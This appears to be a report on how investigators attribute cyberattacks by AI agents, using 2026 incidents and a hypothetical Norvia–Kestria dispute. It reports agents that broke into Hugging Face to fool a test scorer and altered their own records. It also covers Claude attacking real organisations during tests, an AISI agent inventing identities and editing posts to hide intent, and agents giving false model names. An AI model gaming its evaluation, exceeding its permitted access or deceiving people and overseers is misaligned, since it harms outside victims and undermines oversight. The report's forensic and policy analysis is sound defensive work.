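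Outsiders have checked part of the story. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. This is good evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They were not asked to examine OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of how it found the link on 20 July comes only from the companies.

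Wijk and colleagues also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face had inferred that the agent wanted to steal the answers to its test, but they found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents faced tasks that OpenAI had not realised were impossible. Wijk's team also found that agents had tampered with small parts of some of their own records. The culprit was known by 21 July, but the explanation of its motive was still being revised five weeks later, even though investigators could read its reasoning.

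### A denial that would have been honest and wrong

Until 20 July, OpenAI could have sincerely but wrongly denied that its models had attacked Hugging Face, even after checking with its security team. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July because it was worried that it was a victim itself.

Such a denial would have been sincere rather than plausible deniability, because as far as OpenAI knew, it had nothing to hide. Investigators usually treat a denial as either true or a lie and look for signs of lying, so they can miss one that is sincere but wrong.

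A company's ignorance of what its agents have done also weakens evidence from intercepted messages and informants, which is otherwise among the hardest to fake. Such evidence reveals what people know and what they have ordered. A spy reading OpenAI executives' email on 18 July would probably have found them wondering whether the hacker had taken their data, and would have reasonably reported that OpenAI was not involved. In fact, OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, though nobody at the company had ordered it.

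Leaders have long made honest but false denials because subordinates kept things from them. In those cases, somebody in the organisation knew and could confess, leak or defect. In July, as far as the published accounts show, nobody at OpenAI knew.

An operator's denial can be sincere but careless. OpenAI had the 27 June and 5 July alarms on file, and it might have found the link sooner if someone had asked whether those agents had ever reached another company's systems. After the 19 July alert gave its staff a reason to search, they found the link in about a day. How reliable an operator's denial is therefore depends a lot on what the operator searched first.

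For Norvia, this means that Kestria's ambassador could sincerely deny everything and still be wrong. The ambassador would have asked the foreign ministry, which would have asked the intelligence services. Unless somebody also asked the laboratories and they checked their records, the denial would show only that the government had not given an order.

### Why there was no international crisis

Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he writes.

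No published account describes American officials suspecting a foreign state between 11 and 20 July. This is only weak evidence that they had no such suspicions, because officials would normally keep them secret. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. Forlini cites a Reuters report that the company had told the FBI, which declined to comment. It remains unclear what the government knew and when.

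Schneier's claim seems too strong for what happened. The agents took credentials and source code from Hugging Face, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests. The United States has accused China of much larger thefts without each accusation causing a crisis. If the agents had shut down a port, as in Norvia, the claim would be much easier to believe.

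His example is still useful, because the evidence on 16 July would have looked the same: a very capable agent, an interest in hacking data and no known operator. The case could easily have ended differently. OpenAI got in touch because it wanted some credentials cancelled, and it was contacting a company in its own country that it already did business with. A Chinese laboratory that found American credentials in its agents' files might have kept quiet for fear of prosecution or of its own government. If it had then denied involvement before it knew the truth, American officials would have had little reason to believe it.

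OpenAI's confession may also have been easier to make than it looks, because an AI company can gain something by admitting that its model is a skilled hacker. A government would gain much less by admitting that it had lost control of such a model. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told Computer Weekly that either OpenAI had failed to isolate its models or the episode was a marketing ploy to show how capable they were. He has a point about the marketing value, though a ploy is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's evidence.

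### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

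Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests that day, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the victims on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected anything.

All the tests came from an outside contractor, Irregular. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company and find hidden data. When it could not find the target or the data, it ended up attacking real systems.

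The victims could not have identified the attacker by asking who would want to attack them. In one case, the contractor had given its fictional company a name that happened to match a real company's web address. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs such programs to scan them, and Claude had not known the company existed. The third victim had a weakly protected website, which Claude found after scanning about 9,000 targets.

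Criminals also pick victims by scanning at random, so the third victim's investigators might have worked out how it was chosen, though not who chose it. The company with the unlucky name would have had no such clue. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model there downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. To the owner, that would look like sabotage, perhaps by a rival or former employee.

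The later assessment also raises the number of incidents to four. The July review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, had missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling material for METR to examine. In one of them, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems, about seven months before Anthropic knew.

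A victim of the January break-in who read the 30 July announcement would have had good reason to rule out Anthropic. Anthropic had not lied, and unlike OpenAI before 19 July, it had looked for break-ins by its models. It examined 141,006 runs and still got the number of break-ins wrong. A government that asked a laboratory to check its records for an attack might also get an honest but wrong answer.

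Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show how many unknown incidents the method would miss. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools, tested on the same material, would have missed the software-library case because the model's written reasoning led the tool to treat the setting as a simulation.

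Anthropic also revised its explanation of why Claude attacked real systems. In July it said Claude believed they were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims from what the models had written. Even a developer with complete records can therefore get the motive wrong at first.

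### When the operator is a government

The operators in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, but in another incident the operator was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

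AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

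AISI's security staff caught this on 28 July, when they noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI therefore knew the agent was its own almost as soon as it knew something was wrong. The people affected had only the false identities as clues until AISI and the code-hosting site GitHub contacted them.

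To an investigator, that behaviour would look like careful espionage, because random criminals seldom study individual volunteers, build up false identities and cover their tracks when challenged. If a human intruder had done these things, each would also be evidence of intent. AISI had told the agent to solve a hacking exercise. AISI thinks the agent became deceptive because it was pursuing that task persistently, and says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

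The question of whose agent it was would also have had more than one correct answer. Anthropic made the model and AISI operated the agent. Because AISI is a government body, Britain was in a sense the sponsor too, although it had paid for a safety test.

If a foreign agency had traced the traffic through Tor, it would have correctly identified the computers and their operator, the British government. Most analysts would then have wrongly concluded that Britain was trying to plant malicious code in public software.

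## How have investigators identified the people behind AI-run attacks?

Spies and criminals have deliberately used AI agents to break into strangers' systems, whereas test agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did so without anyone there intending it. Investigators who caught the deliberate attacks therefore had a person to look for, and how close they came to identifying that person depended largely on whose records they could read.

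### An espionage campaign seen by the AI's provider

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software with the Claude model, to break into organisations. Over the next ten days it traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and alerted the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002.

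The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and decided when to begin an attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper and which data to take. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Claude AI Used by Chinese-Back Hackers in Spy Campaign* (2025) reports that people made four to six decisions per hack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

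Each victim could see only the intrusion into its own network. Anthropic could see all the targets, because the group had given them to Claude, and could also read the operators' instructions. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and had split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. The false story is good evidence that they knew Claude would otherwise refuse. Anthropic also found signs that the operators had handed their access to other teams, which suggests an organisation rather than a lone hacker.

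AI providers also have account records, since someone has to open an account, usually pay for it, and log in from somewhere. Anthropic has not said which of these records, if any, pointed to China. It could see only the group's use of Claude, not its use of other tools.

Claude also often exaggerated its results in these records, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. A provider that believed all of its model's reports would therefore count break-ins that never happened.

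### What outsiders could check

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company did not disclose how it identified the hackers or which organisations they attacked. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator "or attribution hint". Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, writes in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that investigators usually publish indicators so that others can search their own systems for the same attack.

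Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, told reporters he was not familiar with the report, but objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking. Anthropic had published no evidence for him to rebut.

The critics were right that the public could not check the attribution, but indicators alone would probably not have settled it. The group relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download, so a list of its tools would have fitted many attackers. Server addresses would have helped other companies check whether the same people had attacked them, but would not have shown who employed those people. Anthropic shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which were better placed to judge.

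Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* makes a circumstantial case that a Chinese group was responsible. Many Chinese hacking groups operate as businesses, breaking into organisations on a large scale and selling what they steal to government and commercial customers. A campaign against 30 organisations at once fits that model. But the article adds that Russian criminals or Iranian hackers could have run a similar campaign with the same tools, so the fit shows little more than that a Chinese group is plausible.

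It also doesn't make clear what "state-sponsored" means, since a hacking business may choose its own targets and look for a buyer afterwards. Anthropic did not say whether Chinese officials ordered the attacks or merely tolerated them.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), lists indicators for several cases, including that of a group that spied on Ukrainian and European governments and stole drone technology. Anthropic gives the online handle of one Russian-speaking operator and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's analysts had presumably read that reporting, so the agreement is weaker support than it might seem. But Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in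 July, an attack on guests through hotel Wi-Fi, so outsiders could compare two companies' accounts of the same activity.

### A criminal who had to make contact

In an earlier case, which Anthropic labelled GTG-2002, an attacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to Particle News' *Anthropic details AI-driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude*, the attacker demanded ransoms ranging from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to set the amounts and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic says people were far more involved in directing this operation than in GTG-1002.

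The attacker had told the victims the motive, so they didn't have to infer it. An extortionist, unlike a spy, also has to give each victim a way to reply and somewhere to send the money, and police can trace both. A ransom demand can be fake, as NotPetya's was, but victims and police can test it by checking whether anyone answers and whether the attacker has the data.

Anthropic's public account identified the attacker only by a label. The company banned the accounts, built a filter to catch similar behaviour and passed technical indicators to partners and authorities. None of this required the attacker's name, though police would need it to make an arrest. Most cases probably end with the attacker unnamed. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, and closing an account does not require knowing who was using it.

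### exploit_agent: Russian comments and no named culprit

On 16 November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group, in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described an AI system it called "exploit_agent". Google believes the system carried out the first cyberattack with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. When a software maker released an update, the system worked out which weakness it fixed and attacked computers without the update. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had also acted without a person directing them, but nobody had wanted an attack.

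Google's researchers found the system on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims (Matthews 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*), so they could read the attacker's own files. Otto explains that the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code. One comment is an instruction to enter API keys in the configuration file and not in a chat. (An API key is a password that lets a program use an online service, such as a hosted AI model.) Google concluded that the hackers spoke Russian but did not name a group or state.

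Google was right to stop there. Language traces are among the easiest clues to fake, and even genuine Russian comments could come from someone in Ukraine, Kazakhstan or Israel. AI weakens the clue further, because coding assistants also write comments, usually in the language of the person asking. The note about API keys is typical of what an assistant writes for its user. If an assistant did write it, somebody probably gave instructions in Russian or asked the assistant to write in Russian.

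The stolen data pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. A system that attacked every out-of-date computer it could find would have hit many countries, so a person probably steered it towards France. This suggests that somebody wanted these attacks, but it doesn't narrow down the suspects much.

The next day, the American news site Human Events dropped Google's caution in an article headlined *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* (Stevenson, 2026). The headline replaced Russian-speaking hackers with Russian bots, which gave the attack a nationality and left out the people behind it.

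### What automation removes and what it leaves

Many traditional clues come from the person at the keyboard, and an agent changes what they are worth:

| Clue | When people do the hacking | When agents do it |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Activity stops for nights and lunch breaks | Activity continues, though any human approvals still come in waking hours |
| Typing errors and favourite commands | They can recur from one break-in to the next | The model does the typing |
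| Skill | Difficult work suggests a large, well-funded team | One person may be enough |
| Choice of targets | It reflects what the attacker wants | It still does, if a person made the choice |
| Payments | Attackers rent servers and may collect ransoms | They also pay for AI accounts, or steal them |
| Set-up files | People can keep their plans in their heads | Agents need instructions, target lists and passwords in writing |
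| Noise | A patient intruder can stay quiet | Agents often try many things very fast |

Losing the attacker's skill as a clue matters most in cases like Stuxnet, where it pointed to a state. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. One of its examples is a French-speaking hacktivist who got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media outlets, and built a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

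Operators' working hours are still sometimes visible in AI-run attacks. In GTG-1002, people approved each major step, and an AI provider can see when those approvals arrive. A victim may notice only a pause between the scan of its network and the attack. By contrast, exploit_agent needed no approvals, so its activity would not have shown when its operator slept.

Automation can leave far more written evidence behind. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a hacker who gave orders to an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram. The hacker had been careful, emptying folders after use and sending traffic to Western AI tools through an intermediary. But in response to an order, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home folder and exposed everything in it, including keys, target lists, a history of typed commands and records of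 the agent's own sessions. Unit 42 points out that this evidence would not have existed if the hacker had done the work by hand.

Unit 42 used aliases and GitHub activity to place the hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. This finding has some independent support, because OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 described the hacker as an opportunist and named no sponsor. The agent attacked systems inside China indiscriminately, which would look like crime to an analyst who saw nothing else. But the hacker also spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia by hand, and an analyst who saw only that might suspect a spy.

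### Knowing the person without knowing the sponsor

An AI provider can sometimes come closer to identifying the person behind an attack than any victim could. Anthropic traced an espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province, and found that one had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this, but people often use one AI account for both work and personal tasks, such as preparing for an interview, so the details may have come from the operators' own use of its models.

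These agents kept working while their owners were away. They looked for flaws in security products and collected public material on foreign militaries, which Anthropic says matched a state's intelligence priorities. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. But Anthropic did not name any agency that had hired or instructed the students. They may have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building a portfolio for job applications. Their names would be enough for a prosecutor, but a foreign minister deciding whether to accuse Beijing would still lack the most important fact, which is whether the state directed them.

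### Different attackers with the same tools

Investigators link break-ins by the attackers' habits, but those habits may now come from software that anyone can download for free. PentAGI, for instance, is a publicly available system that uses AI agents to test a network's defences by attacking it. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking extortionist and the French-speaking hacktivist, who had no connection with each other, both had public systems of this kind. Google saw a tool based on PentAGI scanning organisations across Asia, according to Matthews. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders advice about intruders who use ARTEX, another such system.

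Two attacks run with PentAGI may therefore look alike even if one came from a spy agency and the other from a teenager. Investigators can compare what each operator added, such as the servers, the target list and the standing instructions to the agents. Victims seldom see those instructions, but a provider may, or a researcher may find them on a badly secured server.

Just Security argues that Anthropic could discover GTG-1002 only because the group used a hosted model rather than an open-weight one. The operator of exploit_agent already combined hosted models with locally run ones. The Zhuhai hacker mainly used a hosted model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that should have had records of the account, but foreign investigators might struggle to get them.

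### When the account belongs to another victim

Account records can also point to an innocent customer. Anthropic explains that thieves who take a customer's API key can use the model for free and hide their identity, because the provider's records show the customer. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed the attacks in with the owners' normal traffic. Extortionists linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Some attackers buy access from unofficial resellers, so the provider may see only the reseller.

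If a developer told Norvia that the agent in its port had run on the account of a Kestrian engineering firm, the firm could be the attacker, or it could be another victim that had left a key exposed online. To tell which, Norvia would need to know whether the firm had reported a theft, where the agent's instructions had come from, and whether the account had been used for anything similar before.

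## What evidence could show whether an AI was following orders?

The account behind an attack may belong to another victim, so Norvia would also want evidence of what somebody told the agent to do. Norvia's engineers have almost none of that. Intelligence services and the companies that hosted the model and rented out the servers have the rest.

| Who holds the evidence | What they have | What it can show | How it can mislead or disappear |
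|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Logs of the agent's actions, files it left, text it wrote | What the agent seemed to want, and perhaps which model it used | Attackers can stage a goal, give a false model name or wipe the logs |
| The developer or host of the model | Instructions, written reasoning, network records | Whether a person asked for the harm | The holder can alter or delete records, and the reasoning may omit the real grounds |
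| Cloud and computing companies | Rental accounts, payments, connection records | Who paid for the computers, and when | Attackers use stolen cards and other people's machines |
| Intelligence services | Intercepted messages, informants | Whether officials planned the attack or were surprised by it | The right people may never have discussed it where anyone could hear |

### What the victim can see

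What an agent searched for is often a victim's best clue to whether it was following orders. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes files that OpenAI's agents left in two public repositories during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The firm retrieved 510 of the files, covering about eight and a half hours. One of the agents' tools searched a whole group of servers for the names of the test the agents were taking and the group behind its grading service, which would have been of little use to a thief or a spy.

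Other tools in the same collection listed everything in a cloud account, searched backup copies of hard drives and tried to get into a database. HiddenLayer found nothing in the files to distinguish the agents from an attacker with much broader aims, and it left the question of motive to others. Someone who found only those tools would reasonably have suspected espionage.

The files showed that an AI agent was probably at work. The agents wrote the same login procedure at least three times when they could have reused it, and they launched one attack on six copies of the same program within six minutes, with identical results. A human attacker would seldom waste that much effort. But an agent under orders could be just as wasteful, so the repetition is no evidence of who sent it.

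Lists of warning signs have a similar weakness. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators that people are losing control of an AI system, including deception of its operators, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. They designed the list for early warning, not attribution. Most of these signs would be good evidence of disobedience, since an agent that hides its work from its own operator is probably not doing as it was told, but they are visible only from the operator's side. The victim mainly sees the agent stealing passwords and taking over computers, which an obedient hacking agent also does.

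Pauses for human approval can reveal a human operator, but an agent that never pauses may still have had orders from the start. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who studied ways of detecting hacking agents, say that distinguishing highly autonomous agents that people control from those that nobody controls is an "unsolved" challenge.

### Which model was it?

Victims can also try to work out which model an agent used. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require paperwork before handing over fake passwords. One decoy asks which model the visitor is running, then asks for short pieces of writing, such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change. The researchers attacked the decoys with 15 models and seven tasks, such as stealing data or getting in quietly.

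The researchers identified the model behind each agent in two ways. Agents often gave several names, so the researchers took the first one that was not a placeholder or a name agents commonly borrow from a retired model. This was right in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. They also compared the agents' writing with samples from each model by counting short sequences of letters. Writing style alone picked the right model out of 15 in only 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another. Using the style test when an agent gave no usable name raised overall accuracy to between 90% and 92%.

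Agents often gave false names without being told to. Of 16,925 declarations, 7,854 named something other than the model writing them, and 13 of the 15 models at some point falsely gave the name of a Claude model from 2024. In one run, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave the name of an old Google model. A model name in Norvia's logs could therefore implicate the wrong company or country even if nobody meant to mislead investigators.

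Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give a particular false name. The agents complied in 92% of runs, and the name test's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the right model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the order. That is encouraging, but these six models were easier to recognise by style than the full set, and nobody had told them to disguise their writing. To counter false names, the researchers accepted a name only if they had writing samples from that model. This raised accuracy to 79%, but all the false names were of models outside their collection. An attacker who chose the name of a model in the collection would probably have got past the rule.

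The style test also always picks the closest match among the models it has writing samples for. It would have misidentified the unreleased prototype that OpenAI was testing in July, because no outsider had samples of its writing.

The accuracy of other methods has depended on the test conditions. Pasquini and colleagues cite a system called Trace, which identified the right family of models in 98% of sessions from the commands an agent typed, but it had only seven models to choose from in a single scenario. Another method uses token counts, which show how a service splits text into pieces before a model reads it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that a method of this kind worked perfectly during development but caught only half of the eligible matches in a fresh test. These methods will probably be less accurate outside the laboratory.

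Identifying the model gets easier with more access. If Norvia could query a suspect service directly, it could ask many questions with one-word answers and compare the spread of replies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested this method on 165 models and identified the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Police who seized the model's files would have a better chance, since *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods that examine a model from the inside are more reliable than those that use only its output.

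Even if investigators were certain which model was used, they would still have many suspects. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents built from the same release share the same digital fingerprint, so knowing the model isn't enough to single out an agent. For Norvia, a model name would mainly help identify which company to telephone.

### What decoys have caught

Some researchers keep decoy computers on the internet permanently, though most victims don't have one running when an intruder arrives. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so every visit is suspicious. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in the text that their decoys displayed. Ordinary hacking software ignores such text, but an AI agent may read and obey it. To rule out people, they also timed the visitor's replies. Their own test agents typically took about 1.7 seconds,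 and a person needs longer to read and type.

In about three months the project recorded 8,130,731 attempts and found eight possible AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because it took more than ten seconds between commands. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the project had recorded over 21 million attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which passed both tests. The agent counts are low partly because the decoys looked like ordinary, low-value targets. An agent sent to break into a port would have had no reason to visit them.

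The decoys also asked any agent that took the bait to reveal its original instructions. An honest reply would be the most direct evidence a victim could get, because it would contain the order itself. The one fast-replying agent that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail did not reveal its instructions.

Newer agents are harder to trick. Pasquini and colleagues hid a request for the model's name in a decoy and ran 30 attacks on it. The agents often sent something back, but never their real names, and in the runs the researchers examined closely, every agent recognised the trick. Hidden instructions may therefore still show that a visitor is an AI agent, but not which one. When the request was instead presented as a routine part of logging in, the agents gave the correct name in 14 of 15 runs.

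### Identifiers for agents

An agent could also carry identification. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an ID that anyone dealing with it could use to look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that would link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, the parties Norvia is trying to find.

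After the July break-in, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) called for verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. Under such a rule, Norvia's port would accept an outside agent only if the agent had an ID the port could check against a register. If the shipping firm's agent then started reading files it had no reason to read, the port could block it and call the firm.

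Mittelsteadt and colleagues, who support agent IDs, list several ways around them. Most agents running on an attacker's own model will have no ID. An agent using an ordinary web browser may look like a person. Thieves can steal IDs, careful attackers can keep changing them, and a hijacked agent still carries a valid one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should reveal the user, and without that link a foreign government would learn little about who gave the orders. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

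Agent IDs would help most when the operator is careless but honest. A missing ID would not show that an agent was under hostile orders, since an agent that had escaped from a laboratory's test would probably lack one too.

### What the developer can see

The developer's record of an agent's instructions is the best evidence of whether a person asked for the harm. But a large provider hosts many sessions at once, so investigators have to find the right one. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face did this by matching stolen credentials. Chocron and colleagues propose creating a match deliberately. An authorised investigator would plant marked content where the agent will read it, note the time, and ask the provider which session received it.

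If the operator is not trying to hide, the mark can be a random code. In the researchers' tests, the search found every code that reached the model. An operator who is hiding can have software rewrite everything before the model sees it, which would destroy the code. The researchers therefore also marked pages and conversations with combinations of ordinary features, such as a topic, a layout or a tone of voice, which tend to survive rewording. With five such features, the provider recognised 96% to 97% of marked sessions. It also wrongly matched 1.5% to 10.6% of unmarked ones, depending on the setting. If 10,000 other sessions were running at the time, that would mean 150 to 1,060 false leads, so people would need to check the matches.

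An operator who knows the full list of possible features can do more to prevent recognition. When the researchers' software looked for those features and replaced them, recognition fell to 71% for hacking agents and 19% for conversations. In separate hacking tests with more features, the rewriting also cut the agent's success rate, in one case from 31% to 9%. The scheme works only if the agent is still active and the provider answers honestly. Norvia's intruder kept going for thirty hours, which might have been long enough to use it.

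Once the developer has found the session, it can check whether the harmful instruction came from the operator. Somebody else may have hijacked the agent by hiding a command in a web page or document that it read. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a method that searches an agent's records for the point where such a command entered. It found the right point in 94 of 100 sampled cases, compared with 76 for the best existing method. The attacks averaged only four actions each, whereas Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, and the method might do much worse on a record that long.

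An operator can also hide the real plan from the developer, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did by splitting up their work. Anthropic notes that they used only about as many hacking techniques as attackers it rates as medium risk, and stood out because they had built software that made an agent link the stages together. It expects requests to a model to become less useful for judging how dangerous a user is. If the plan is in the operator's own software, the developer may find only routine requests and no order to attack anyone.

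### Can investigators trust a model's written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this is imperfect evidence of why they acted, because it may leave out what influenced them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse.

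An investigator should not conclude much from a reason the agent leaves out. If its reasoning never mentions Kestria's boundary dispute, the dispute may still have been in its instructions. What the agent does write is more useful when its actions match. For example, if it writes that it is looking for test answers and then searches a server for the name of the test, the two records support each other. Even so, reading such text led Anthropic to overstate its claims about Claude's motives in its first account.

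Running the same agent again may be a better test of whether it needed an order. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, agents took unauthorised action against outsiders in about one run in twelve. If Kestria claimed an accident, investigators could ask to repeat the task with the same model and instructions and count how often the agent broke into a port. The claim would be believable if this happened once in twelve runs, but very doubtful if it never happened in ten thousand. But models can behave differently when they detect a test, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list among the behaviours researchers have already observed.

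Written reasoning can also be faked. Inventing thousands of pages of it would be risky for a developer with outside auditors and a reputation to protect, but an operator running an open-weight model on its own computers could have the model produce as many pages as it liked. If Kestria's military handed over a file of such reasoning, Norvia should give it about as much weight as a Kestrian file name.

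### Bills, traffic and private conversations

An agent needs computers to run on, and the date they were rented matters as much as the name on the rental. A server rented and set up three weeks before the attack suggests that a person prepared for it, while a server the agent took over during the attack is consistent with either an accident or an order. The name may be another victim's, as with stolen API keys. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, a security company's study of nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoy AI systems, found attackers running hacking agents through AI services that other people had left exposed.

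Chocron and colleagues think that investigators who combine such records with legal orders can solve individual cases. They worry about how long each case takes, because every company has its own records and permissions. A prosecutor may be able to accept that delay, but Norvia's ministers need an answer by their meeting on Monday.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that agents built for particular tasks leave recognisable patterns in their network traffic, even when it is encrypted. A network company or intelligence service might therefore be able to tell that a server in Kestria was running a certain type of agent on Sunday night. However, the study was about the privacy of ordinary users, and an attacker could try to disguise the pattern.

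Intelligence services can add evidence of what people said to each other. If a Kestrian agency planned the attack, somebody probably chose the port, got approval and reported the result. If it was an accident, officials would be more likely to ask each other on Monday morning what had happened. Intercepted calls of that kind would be good evidence that those officials had not given the order, although another agency might have.

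With AI agents, an attack that once needed a team now needs fewer people, who have less to discuss. Overhearing no planning is therefore weaker evidence that a state is innocent. If Norvia's spies hear nothing, Kestria could be innocent, or three people could have arranged everything in one room.

### An invented example with numbers

Analysts can combine these clues with Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each explanation, then multiply it by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true. Finally, they rescale the results to add up to one.

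In this invented example, an intruder breaks into a Norvian company that stores engineering files for the navy. Because of the boundary dispute, analysts start with a 50% probability that a state did it, 40% that criminals did and 10% that an AI agent acted autonomously. They then find signs of an AI agent, which they would expect in 60% of attacks by states or criminals, since some still work by hand, and in 90% of autonomous attacks. They also find that the intruder ignored the naval files and searched for the answers to a hacking test. They would expect this from only 2% of spies or thieves, but from 60% of agents that had escaped from a test.

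| | State | Criminal | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of signs of an AI agent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Estimate after those signs | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood of a search for test answers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Estimate after the search | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Likelihood of the search if a state might stage it | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Estimate with possible staging | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
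| Likelihood of matching developer logs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
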